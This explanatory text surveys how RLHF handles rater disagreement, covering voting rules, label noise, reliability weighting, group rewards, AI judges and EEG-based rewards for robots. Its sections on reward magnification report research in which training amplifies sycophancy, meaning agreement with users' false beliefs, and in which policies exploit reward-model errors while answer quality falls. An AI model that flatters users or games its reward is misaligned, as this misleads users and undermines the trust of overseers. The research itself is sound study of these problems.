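The Borda count breaks the third condition, as in the earlier example, where C's presence moved B above A. Other rules break other conditions, so a developer has to decide which failure is most acceptable. Developers make this decision when they choose a training objective, even if they never think about it. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) shows that changing the loss function, the formula that training minimises, changes the voting rule that a reward model follows. The usual Bradley–Terry loss corresponds to the Borda count, and the paper constructs losses that correspond to other classical rules.

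Arrow's theorem rules out a guarantee for every possible set of rankings, but a rule for combining them can still work well when most raters agree. The theorem also assumes that each voter ranks all the options, whereas an RLHF rater usually sees only a few pairs. It leaves out strength of preference, which scores can record. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* calls Arrow-style results "suggestive but not directly dispositive" for RLHF.

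A system does not have to give everyone the top-ranked answer. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) points out that a policy that always picks the option with the highest Borda score cannot express a lack of consensus. A policy that varied its answers, or asked the user what they wanted, would not have that limitation.

### Unanimous and divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a reward model could at least learn to be less confident about divisive answers. They used MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the datasets for which they released individual votes. They built reward models from Meta's language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, training some on one merged label per pair and others on every rater's vote.

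They then measured how strongly each model favoured one answer over the other in new pairs. A probability near 50% indicates little preference, and one near 100% indicates a strong preference. On "undisputed" pairs, no rater opposed the majority's choice. On "strongly divided" pairs, some raters significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other.

| Pairs | MultiPref, merged labels | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, merged labels | HelpSteer2, all votes |
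|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisputed | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Mostly ties | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| All divided | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Strongly divided | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

On MultiPref, the models' confidence was about the same whether raters agreed or disagreed. On HelpSteer2, it was only a few points lower for pairs that divided raters. Training on all the votes lowered confidence for both kinds of pair but didn't make it any better at distinguishing them.

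Zhang and colleagues also calculated how often a model gave a strongly divided pair a smaller reward gap than a pair on which raters agreed. Random guessing would score 0.5. The standard reward models, including some trained on HelpSteer2's numerical scores, scored between 0.438 and 0.489, slightly worse than guessing.

Reward models trained on merged labels have trouble telling split votes from unanimous ones because a three-to-one vote and a four-to-zero vote become the same label. Training on every vote keeps the difference in the data, but the model can use it only if it learns which features of a text divide people. The model also has only one number, the reward gap, to express both how much better an answer is and how widely people agree.

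MultiPref's held-out pairs included only 127 undisputed and 178 divided ones, so the gap between 78.6% and 79.8% is too small to mean much. But a model that could detect disagreement should have shown a large gap in the other direction. The models were clearly less confident about pairs that most raters called ties, so they had learned to detect some close calls, but not the pairs that divided raters.

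AI judges have a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues asked a language model to compare the same kinds of answers and allowed it to call a tie. On MultiPref, it picked a winner in 73.8% of the pairs that divided human raters and 73.1% of the undisputed ones. When raters were split between an answer that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge usually chose the one that complied. Replacing human raters with an AI judge may therefore hide a disagreement without resolving it.

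### Training on wrong labels

Some disagreement is plain error, and here the arithmetic is kinder. Suppose a share p of the correct labels favour A, and each label flips at random with probability e. The share of recorded labels that favour A is then

0.5 + (1 − 2e) × (p − 0.5)

If 90% of labels would favor A over B but a fifth of all labels flip at random, 74% of the recorded labels favor A. The reward gap shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05, but A still gets the higher reward. With enough data, this remains true as long as fewer than half the labels flip.

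The number of labels needed can be large, though. If a fraction e of labels flip, the lead is multiplied by 1 − 2e, so measuring it with the same relative precision takes roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels. That is about 6 times as many when 30% of labels flip, 25 times at 40%, and 100 times at 45%.

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, found a pattern consistent with this. They added errors to preference labels, then used DPO to train one model to summarise Reddit posts and another to reply in conversations. They used a larger reward model both to supply the "correct" labels and to measure the win rate, which is how often the trained model's text beat the starting model's.

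When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly with 45% of labels wrong, but at 50%, where the labels were random, it made the model worse. Errors did similar damage whether they were equally likely on all pairs or more common on close ones. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model generally didn't help.

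These were small models by today's standards, and no people judged the results. Newer experiments point the same way, although they measure different things:

- *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some of HelpSteer2's labels with random ones and trained reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B. They scored 80.4% on a standard test with 25% random labels, 75.7% with 50%, and 53.2% with 100%, which is close to guessing. Scores on safety questions held up better than scores on reasoning and difficult chats.
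- *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) made errors more likely on some pairs than on others and tested the trained policies. DPO and a related method, SimPO, got worse quickly as errors increased, while methods designed for noisy labels held up better.
- *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) corrupted a different kind of label, which records which of two preferences is stronger. With half of these labels flipped, the trained models' win rates fell.

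The percentages in these studies are not directly comparable. A random label between two options is right half the time, so 50% random labels correspond to about 25% wrong ones in Gao and colleagues' experiment. On that scale, the fairly mild drop to 75.7% fits the earlier finding. However, a test of a reward model may not predict how well the final policy behaves. In the experiment with preference strength, one version predicted people's choices slightly more accurately as the errors increased, even though its answers got worse.

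Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used software to flag suspicious labels in real datasets. It flagged 3.6% of labels in HelpSteer, Nvidia's earlier dataset, 39% in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and 48% in SHP, a dataset of preferences from Reddit. These figures are hard to accept as error rates because the software flags labels that are unlikely under a trained model, which can be sincere minority opinions as easily as mistakes. Also, if 48% of SHP's labels were random errors, no model could predict more than about 52% of them, yet Gao and colleagues cite a reward model that matched SHP's labels on 74% of pairs.

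### How training magnifies a small reward gap

Training a policy can turn a modest majority into near-total dominance. For an ideal policy with the drift penalty τ from the first section,

odds of A over B after training = odds before training × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / τ)

Suppose the untrained policy uses A and B equally often, and 60% of raters prefer A, which gives a reward gap of 0.41. With τ at 1, the trained policy uses A 60% of the time, matching the raters' split. With τ at 0.1, it uses A about 98% of the time. The reward model predicts the split correctly in both cases, but the second policy uses B only about 2% of the time, although 40% of raters preferred it.

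The same formula magnifies shared biases. If two answers are equally good, raters' independent mistakes cancel out and the reward gap approaches zero as the data grow. A shared bias leaves a gap however much data there is. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example from the previous section, a small gap more than tripled the odds of the comforting reply.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed one such bias, a preference for answers that agree with the user. They proved that weak optimisation makes a chatbot agree with false beliefs more often if the reward model scores answers that agree with those beliefs higher, on average, than answers that correct them.

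A majority for agreement is not always enough to cause this, because the effect depends on the average log-odds across pairs of answers, and a few lopsided votes can outweigh many close ones. Suppose the agreeing answer gets 55% of the vote in nine pairs but only 5% in a tenth. The nine pairs contribute log-odds of about 0.20 each, or 1.8 in total, and the tenth contributes −2.9, so the average favours correction. Under stronger optimisation, a few agreeing answers with unusually high rewards can shift the result back towards agreement.

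To test how often reward models favour agreement with users, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

They then generated several ordinary answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. The experiment does not show that human raters caused the reward model's bias, because a reward model can also favour agreement if it fails to recognise which answer is correct.

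Random errors can cause trouble at this stage too. Because datasets are finite, some answers get rewards that are too high by chance, and a policy trained to maximise reward will tend to find them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite simulations in which the learned reward kept rising after answer quality, as measured by a larger reward model, had begun to fall. Pan and colleagues argue that reward models memorise some labelling errors and that policy training then amplifies them.

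Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because a rater who shares the user's mistake will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it. They have not tested this, but a developer could by having the prompt's author and an independent rater rate the same answers.

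## What can training do with disagreement besides averaging it?

Suppose three of five raters judge a chatbot's reply harmful and two judge it harmless. A majority vote hides the split, and a single shared reward hides the reason for it, as the previous section showed. Other training methods use more of the information in the five votes, but each relies on its own assumption about why the two dissenters disagreed.

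### Weighting votes by reliability

Perhaps some of the five are better at the task than others. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate each rater's reliability without knowing the right answers. It needs many items with several votes each, and works like this:

1. Start with a provisional answer for every reply, such as the majority vote.
2. For each rater, calculate how often they say "harmful" when the provisional answer is "harmful", and how often they say it when the provisional answer is "not harmful".
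3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each reply is harmful. Votes from raters who are rarely wrong count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Suppose three of five raters call a reply harmful and two call it harmless. Suppose also that half of all replies are harmful, that raters err independently, and that a rater with accuracy a is right that often on both harmful and harmless replies. Each "harmful" vote then multiplies the odds that the reply is harmful by a/(1 − a), and each "harmless" vote divides them by the same amount. If all five raters have an accuracy of 0.7, two votes on each side cancel out, the odds are 0.7/0.3, and the probability that the reply is harmful is 70%. If the three who said "harmful" have an accuracy of 0.6 and the other two 0.9, the odds are 1.5³/9², or about 0.04, and the probability falls to 4% because the more accurate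 raters' votes count for more.

But this method can also discount a minority that is right. Suppose the same five people rate 100 replies and split the same way on 20 of them, because the two dissenters know a dialect in which an apparent slur is an ordinary word. The method starts from the majority vote, so it estimates that the three never make mistakes and that the two are wrong on 20 replies. In the next round, it gives the majority's answer on those 20 a probability of 100%, although only 60% of the raters chose it. The method measures agreement with an estimated answer, and it assumes that raters make mistakes independently. A developer can reduce the danger by having someone who knows the dialect check some of the disputed replies.

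Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, built this calculation into chatbot training. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), works on comparisons, so imagine that our five raters choose between the reply and a refusal, and three choose the refusal. RGPO estimates whether the true preference is for the reply, for the refusal or a tie, and drops the pair if a tie is most likely. Otherwise it multiplies the pair's training loss by a weight:

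weight = ½ × (1 + tanh(1 − H))

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is one side's share of the votes after adjusting for reliability, and H measures how evenly the votes split, from 0 for a unanimous vote to 1 for an even one. With equally reliable raters, our 3–2 pair gets a weight of 0.51, a 4–1 pair gets 0.64 and a unanimous pair gets 0.88, so the 3–2 pair still counts more than half as much as the unanimous one.

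Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, with two language models and three training methods. In one test, automated judges compare a model's answers with GPT-4's and adjust for length. RGPO raised the win rate on this test in all twelve combinations, although some gains were below one percentage point. On a harder test, it raised the win rate in ten of the twelve. With DPO and Llama 3 on MultiPref, for example, that rate rose from 43.7% to 46.6%.

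The improvement came more from the new labels than from the weights. With the new labels and no weights, the win rate was 45.4%. When Huang and colleagues kept the weights but used simple vote-counting for the labels, it was 42.5%, slightly worse than ordinary DPO. The new labels increased the share of ties in MultiPref from 12% to 29%, so RGPO may have helped partly by leaving out close calls. Removing the pairs that raters felt least sure about gave 45.2%, about half of the improvement.

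The HelpSteer2 results are another reason to doubt that finding reliable people explains the gains. That dataset has no rater IDs, so Huang and colleagues treated all the ratings listed first as one rater's, all those listed second as another's, and so on. RGPO helped there too, even though each of these "raters" may be a mixture of many people. Nobody tested whether the dissenters RGPO overruled were right.

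### Training on every vote

A developer who does not want to decide which raters to trust can keep all five votes. A model that predicts the probability p of a "harmful" vote then has the following average loss on our reply:

loss = −0.6 × ln p − 0.4 × ln(1 − p)

If 60% of raters choose one of two labels and the model gives that label probability p, the cross-entropy loss against the raters' split is −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p). This loss is lowest when p is 0.6, so the model learns to predict the split. If the model trains on the majority label alone, the loss is −ln p, which keeps falling as p approaches 1, so training pushes the model towards certainty.

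*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on this choice. The study recruited 1,095 people, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Each person rated five replies for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness on a five-point agreement scale, giving 27,375 ratings in total, or 5,475 for each quality. The 1,761 replies all concerned gender and came from a chatbot without safety training. Raters of the same reply gave different ratings in 85.3% of cases.

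Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven language models on the toxicity ratings, with five ways of handling disagreement. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (highly toxic).

| Training labels | Average fall in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating, rounded | 0.229 |
| Most common rating, with ties broken at random | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
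| Only replies on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues' main finding is that preserving disagreement reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reductions were 0.242 and 0.158, a difference of 0.084. That is a sizeable effect, but averaging achieved nearly all of it. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by only 0.013 more than averaging did, and Ali and colleagues describe the two methods as comparable.

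Majority voting may have done so badly because many replies had no majority rating. Each reply had about three raters, and with five possible ratings they would often all choose different ones. If three people rate a reply 5, 4 and 2, the "majority" label is a random pick. This would explain why majority voting did hardly better than using one person's rating. The averaged data also had one label per reply, so having fewer labels than the full data probably isn't the main reason majority voting did badly. The unanimous replies did worst, but there were only about 260 of them, which could account for much of that.

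In our example, the five people might rate the statement "this reply is toxic" 5, 4, 4, 2 and 1. The most common rating is 4, but the average is 3.2, which rounds to "neutral", a rating none of them gave. A method can therefore reduce toxicity well and still misrepresent its raters' opinions.

Ali and colleagues also compared rating scales. Five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, three-point ratings by 0.225 and binary ratings by 0.198. The reported 22% advantage of five points over two is therefore a difference of 0.044. The researchers converted the five-point ratings to the simpler scales afterwards and left the neutral ones out of the binary version. The result therefore shows that discarding detail from existing ratings makes the reduction in toxicity smaller, but not how people would have answered on a simpler scale.

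The optimisation method mattered more. Ali and colleagues compared DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which a model writes several answers to a prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. With toxicity and emotional awareness as joint goals, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by 0.020. Emotional awareness rose by 0.084 with DPO and 0.029 with GRPO. The study tested one set-up of each method on models with at most 14 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about how the two compare elsewhere. DPO also reduced toxicity less with the joint goals than when toxicity was its only goal, where the reduction was 0.243.

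All these results rely on GPT-4o-mini to judge toxicity, and its judgements matched those of two human experts 85% of the time on 50 answers. The results show that models trained on every rating became less toxic by that standard, but they don't show that the models served dissenting raters better.

### Should developers leave out disputed pairs?

If a 3–2 vote is hard to learn from, a developer might train only on pairs where raters agree. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) tested this on OpenAI's 2020 summary comparisons. They built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a range of agreement, and one chosen at random. They trained a reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other comparisons.

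The set with a range of agreement gave the most accurate reward model, and the lowest-agreement set gave the worst. Gooding and Mansoor argue that people agree most easily when one summary is obviously worse, for example because of bad grammar, so a model trained only on those pairs learns superficial lessons. By contrast, one pair in their data split its raters 11 to 11, so the votes don't favour either summary.

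The best training set also depended on which quality the reward model was meant to score. Gooding and Mansoor compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. For relevance, the rank correlation was 0.74 with the mixed set and 0.51 with the high-agreement set. For factual consistency with the source, it was 0.35 with the mixed set and 0.75 with the high-agreement set. A developer who mainly wants to catch factual errors might therefore do well to choose pairs on which people agree.

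This experiment is old and covers only summaries, but unlike Ali and colleagues' comparison, it kept the amount of data equal. Together with RGPO's results, it suggests that dropping pairs with no clear winner does little harm, while dropping every pair that isn't unanimous removes useful examples. Our 3–2 pair falls between these two cases, and none of these experiments tested such pairs separately.

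### A reward with a spread

A reward model could also give each reply two numbers, an average and a spread. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who showed that ordinary training ranks options by a Borda count, proposed a version of this called distributional preference learning. Suppose three of our raters score the reply's safety at 2 out of ten and the other two score it at 9. The average is 4.8 and the standard deviation is about 3.4. A reply that everyone scores 4.8 has the same average but no spread, and a developer may want to treat the two replies differently. To be cautious, the developer could subtract the standard deviation from the average, which would lower the disputed reply's score to about 1.4 and leave the other at 4.8.

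Learning the spread from comparisons is harder. If each reply's value to a random rater follows a bell curve, then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here μ is a reply's average value, σ is its spread, and Φ converts the result into a probability. A result near 50% could mean that the averages are close or that the spreads are large. Telling these apart requires comparisons with other replies. A divisive reply will sometimes lose to poor replies and sometimes beat excellent ones, while a mediocre reply that nobody feels strongly about will rarely do either.

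Subtracting the spread of ratings makes a system avoid controversy, which is not always what people need. If an accurate answer about vaccines divides raters more than an evasive one, this rule would favour the evasive answer.

### Separate rewards for groups and individuals

A spread of ratings shows that people disagree but not who holds which view. Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, predicts how each rater would label a new item. The developer then chooses the make-up of a jury, and the jurors' predicted votes decide the label. In our case, a jury with three jurors who rate like the majority and two who rate like the dissenters would call the reply harmful. Replacing one of the three with another dissenter would change the verdict. Someone still has to choose the jury, but others can see and challenge that choice.

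MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, learns a separate reward for each group and then looks for the policy whose worst-off group does best. Suppose our chatbot could give the full reply, refuse, or give a more careful version, and the raters value these as follows:

| Answer | Three who see harm | Two who do not | Average over raters | Worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
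| Full reply | 1 | 9 | 4.2 | 1 |
| Refusal | 9 | 2 | 6.2 | 2 |
| Careful version | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 |

Averaging gives the refusal, and the MaxMin rule gives the careful version. That looks like a fair compromise here, but the rule does not account for the size of the groups. It would give the same answer if 3,000 people wanted a refusal and two did not, so a tiny group with extreme views could have as much influence as everyone else together.

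The rule also requires comparing one group's scores with another's. Under the Bradley–Terry model, adding the same amount to all of a group's scores does not change its predicted choices. If we add 4 to all the scores in the smaller group's column, the worse-off group gets 1 from the full reply, 6 from a refusal and 5 from the careful version. Refusal now wins, although nobody's preferences have changed. The developer therefore has to put the groups' scores on a common scale before using the minimum to choose a reply.

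Ali and colleagues tested whether feedback from different groups produces noticeably different systems by training models on each group's ratings, with equal numbers of ratings in each comparison. On scales from 0 to 1, models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. For emotional awareness, training on liberals' ratings gave scores 0.049 higher than training on conservatives', and training on White participants' ratings gave scores 0.046 higher than training on Black participants'. These effects are small, and they don't show which group got the better model, because the same AI judge scored them all. A model trained on Black participants' ratings might show more emotional awareness by those participants' own standards.

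Group rewards also average over the disagreement inside each group. In this study, alpha for toxicity within groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44. It was 0.38 among both women and men, so the two dissenters in our case could easily belong to the same groups as the other three.

Personal rewards avoid this problem but need far more data from each person than Ali and colleagues collected, since each of their participants rated only five replies. They can also reinforce harmful wishes. Someone who rewards flattery will get a sycophantic chatbot, because no other rater's preferences affect the reward. Someone who wants help harassing a former partner may be very satisfied with the result, but the former partner has no say in the reward. A developer can set limits that apply to everyone and use personal rewards to choose only among the answers that remain. But someone then has to decide whether our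 disputed reply falls within the limits, which is the question the raters disagreed on.

### Asking for a rule or a personal view

Some of this disagreement may come from the wording of the question. "Is this reply harmful?" could mean "does it break our policy?" or "do you find it harmful?", and the three raters may have answered a different question from the other two. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022) argue that dataset creators should explicitly choose one of these meanings. Prescriptive annotation asks raters to apply a single belief, written into the guidelines. Descriptive annotation asks raters for their own beliefs and treats the results much like survey responses.

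A prescriptive question about our reply might be "Does the reply give steps that would help someone injure another person?" If raters split 3–2, either someone has misapplied the rule or the rule is unclear, and the developer should find out which. A descriptive question might be "Would you be comfortable if this chatbot gave you this reply?" A split on this question is the result being measured, so there is nothing to correct. A developer who wants a classifier that enforces one policy needs the prescriptive version, while jury learning and group rewards need the descriptive one.

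When raters apply a rule, it helps to know which one. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that raters normally don't record the guideline behind each label, and proposes a method that stores the two together. If the three raters cited a rule against medical instructions and the two cited an exception for first aid, the developer would know that the rules conflict and could fix them without guessing at the raters' values.

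Someone still has to make the underlying choice under either wording. A prescriptive rule moves it from the raters to the person who writes the guidelines, while descriptive answers leave it to whoever later turns the survey into a reward.

Asking about each reply separately can sometimes show that there is no need to choose between them. In one of Chua and colleagues' examples, a user asks when Malaysia became independent. One rater may expect 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and another 1963, when Malaysia was formed with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. An answer can give both dates.

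### Can an AI judge replace one of the five?

Paying five people per reply is expensive, so developers may want an AI judge to take a rater's place. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a statistical test of whether this is justified. It needs at least three human raters and often between 50 and 100 items:

1. Leave out one rater and measure how often that person agrees with the others on each item.
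2. Measure how often the AI judge agrees with those same others.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the rater, and the share on which the rater does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus an allowance. The allowance reflects the higher cost of people, and is 0.1 for crowd workers and 0.2 for experts.
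5. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose the judge labels our reply harmful. If we leave out one of the three raters who said the same, the other four split evenly, so the judge and the absent rater tie. If we leave out a dissenter, the judge wins because it agrees with three of the remaining four raters, while the dissenter agrees with only one. A judge that answers "not harmful" ties in all five comparisons. The test therefore favours the majority answer, and Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge for categories always predicts the majority vote. For numerical scores, it predicts the average.

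In their experiments with six language models, at least one model passed on nine of ten datasets with some style of prompt. Those models are now old, and the test requires the same people to rate all the items, which large projects rarely arrange. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws three human votes for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The judge passes if the fall in alpha is significantly less (at the 5% level) than a tenth of the human disagreement, defined as 1 minus human alpha. The fall must therefore be less than 0.01 when human alpha is 0.9, and less than 0.08 when it is 0.2.

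Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%) with step-by-step reasoning prompts, and in 95 (47%) with the best prompt for each combination. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one type of prompt. Results varied greatly by subject. All the judges passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but on the 350 DICES conversations about safety, only one of eleven judges raised the agreement of the panel it joined, and most lowered it.

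One dataset, of small photographs, had independent correct answers. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average human rater, eight passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works when there is a right answer.

The test is less suitable when raters disagree about values. In simulations with two groups of raters, a judge that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the pool. Omar and colleagues therefore suggest running the test separately within each group, or rejecting judges that make the panel agree too much as well as too little. They also advise against using the test when alpha among the human raters is below 0.2, because a judge that answers at random can pass once alpha falls below 0.1.

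### Judges that predict the split

Instead of choosing a side, a judge could report that 60% of people would call the reply harmful. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained judges to give such percentages for comparisons between two answers. When they had ten votes per pair, they trained the judge to reproduce the share of votes directly. When they had a single vote, they used reinforcement learning with this reward:

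reward = 1 − (p − y)²

Here p is the judge's stated probability, and y is 1 or 0 depending on the vote. One vote cannot show a 60–40 split, but the reward still encourages an accurate estimate. If 60% of people would vote "harmful", stating 60% earns an average reward of 0.76, while stating 100% earns 0.60. Over thousands of pairs, the judge earns the most reward by learning which kinds of answer divide people.

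Li and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same total number of votes and found that one vote on each of 50,000 pairs worked better than ten votes on each of 5,000. The best judge's mean squared error was 0.076, or a typical error of about 28 percentage points. Some of that error comes from estimating the true split with only ten votes. Even so, a judge this imprecise could easily place our reply on the wrong side of 50%.

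The more serious limitation is that all of these votes came from a language model, not people. Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash play a series of randomly chosen characters and vote as each of them. They used human data in only one test, where their judges agreed with the majority of three experts on up to about 74% of pairs, compared with 66% for GPT-4. That test shows that the judges can often predict the winner of a human vote, but it does not show that they can predict the margin, which a developer would need for a 3–2 split.

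### Choosing one action

Even a perfect forecast of the split does not tell the chatbot whether to send the reply. Li and colleagues note that a developer can turn a probability into a decision by setting a threshold. If p is the probability that the reply is harmful, h is the cost of sending a harmful reply and w is the cost of withholding a harmless one, the chatbot should withhold the reply when

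p > w / (h + w)

If sending a harmful reply is ten times as bad as refusing needlessly, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%, and the chatbot withholds our reply. If refusing needlessly is twice as bad as sending a harmful reply, perhaps because the user is asking how to treat an overdose, the threshold is about 67%, and the chatbot sends the reply.

This formula makes sense if the 60% is the probability that the reply will do harm. When the 60% comes from a 3–2 vote, it may roughly estimate that probability if the raters disagree about facts. If they disagree about values, it is the share of raters who object, and the developer has to decide how much each group's objection should count. A majority rule, a MaxMin rule and a single veto can give different results from the same five votes.

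Choosing at random in proportion to the votes would not avoid this either. The chatbot would send the reply to two users in five and refuse the other three, although all five asked the same thing. A chatbot can sometimes ask the user what they want or offer a careful version instead. A robot arm already moving towards someone with a cup has less room for compromise, as does a self-driving car, even if its developers accept several paths as good during training.

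## How are brain and body signals turned into rewards?

Some researchers record how a person's brain and body respond to a robot's movement, estimate from these responses whether the person noticed something wrong, and use the estimate as a reward. The responses occur even when the person can't stop to fill in a rating form, such as while reaching for a cup.

### Feedback that nobody has to state

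In *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, Poole and Lee (2021) use "explicit feedback" for button presses and simple spoken judgements, "implicit feedback" for social cues such as facial expression and tone of voice, and "intrinsic feedback" for biological signals that arise automatically.

One reason to use brain or body signals is that people struggle to label a fast-moving agent's actions by hand. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) had online workers watch a software agent move through a maze and press one key for each right move and another for each wrong one. When the agent moved every 1.5 seconds, workers caught 53% of its wrong moves. When it moved every half second, they caught only 22%, and their average comfort rating fell from 5.4 to 3.9 out of 7. Both percentages exclude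 workers who labelled fewer than half of the moves.

Xu and colleagues found that EEG gave more accurate labels, but the comparison is not quite fair because the EEG came from five volunteers in a laboratory, who were probably paying closer attention than anonymous workers at home. Speed is also an advantage only while a person is watching or using the system live, since raters in ordinary RLHF judge recorded clips and can take as long as they need.

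Some people cannot press a key. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, give the example of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that can take away speech and movement but leave a person's preferences intact. Some judgements are also hard to express even for people who can speak. A person may find a robot's movement strange without being able to say why.

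### From a brain response to a reward

Most of this research uses the error-related potential (ErrP), a brief change in the EEG after a person perceives an error or an unexpected action. Averaged over many trials, it typically has a negative peak 80 to 300 milliseconds after the event and a positive peak at 200 to 500 milliseconds. But Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis (2022), in *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, found that the peaks and their timing varied between studies, even when the tasks were similar. In any single recording, other brain activity and electrical noise also partly hide the pattern. Researchers therefore train a decoder to recognise it, usually like this:

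1. The person watches a few hundred actions, some of them deliberately wrong. The researchers know which ones are wrong, so they can label each stretch of EEG and train the decoder on it.
2. The robot starts choosing its own actions while the person watches.
3. Software cuts out a short window of EEG after each action, often less than a second long, and filters it to reduce noise.
4. The decoder outputs p, the estimated probability that the person perceived an error.
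5. The learning algorithm converts p into a reward and updates the policy.

Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, use this formula for step 5:

total reward = task reward + α(0.5 − p)

The task reward comes from the robot's surroundings, for example when the robot delivers the cup, and α sets how much the brain signal counts. If α is 0.3 and the decoder estimates a high probability that the person saw an error (p = 0.9), the robot loses 0.12 points. If an error seems unlikely (p = 0.2), it gains 0.09. When p is 0.5, an error is as likely as not, and the brain signal adds nothing.

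Brain and body signals are attractive as rewards because they give the robot some feedback after every action. Early in training, the robot learns almost nothing from a reward given only when it completes the task, because it hardly ever succeeds.

### A robot arm that learned gestures

Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017) gave an early demonstration with live EEG in *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*. Seven people used three hand gestures to move a simulated robot arm left, right or forward. A sensor measured the palm's direction and how far the hand was closed, and the algorithm had to learn which movement each gesture called for.

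During this stage, the EEG was the only source of reward. The algorithm received 1 if the decoder found no sign of an error and 0 if it did. To make the 1s more reliable, the researchers ran the decoder on two overlapping windows of EEG after each movement and gave a 1 only if it found no sign of an error in either.

The decoder identified 95% of the arm's mistakes and 86% of its correct movements, for a balanced accuracy (the average of the two rates) of about 91%. The arm moved correctly in 89% of 90 attempts, with fewer mistakes in the second half than in the first.

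Seven people, two of whom had also done the simulation, then used a real robot arm and chose their gestures freely. The decoder's balanced accuracy was 90%, and the arm moved correctly in 92% of attempts, with 60 attempts per person. However, the decoder's score for catching mistakes rests on little evidence, because the arm made only 34 across all seven people, according to the published figures. The decoder caught 28 of them, including three out of six for one person and four out of seven for another.

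Before each session, the researchers also trained the algorithm on a few examples of another person's gestures, with simulated feedback that was always correct. Some of the 92% therefore comes from this preparation. The arm still learned without it, but only one person tried the system that way.

### More false alarms as the robot improves

Even with a balanced accuracy of 91%, nearly half of the decoder's alarms can be false when most of a robot's actions are correct. Suppose 10% of the actions are errors and the decoder is right 91% of the time about both errors and correct actions. In 1,000 actions, it catches 91 of the 100 errors but also raises an alarm for 81 of the 900 correct actions, so 81 of its 172 alarms, or 47%, are false.

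The share of false alarms depends heavily on how often the robot goes wrong:

| Actions that are errors | Alarms that are false |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 1% | 91% |

If one action in ten were an error, 57% of alarms would be false at the accuracy rates from the 2017 simulation (95% for errors and 86% for correct actions).

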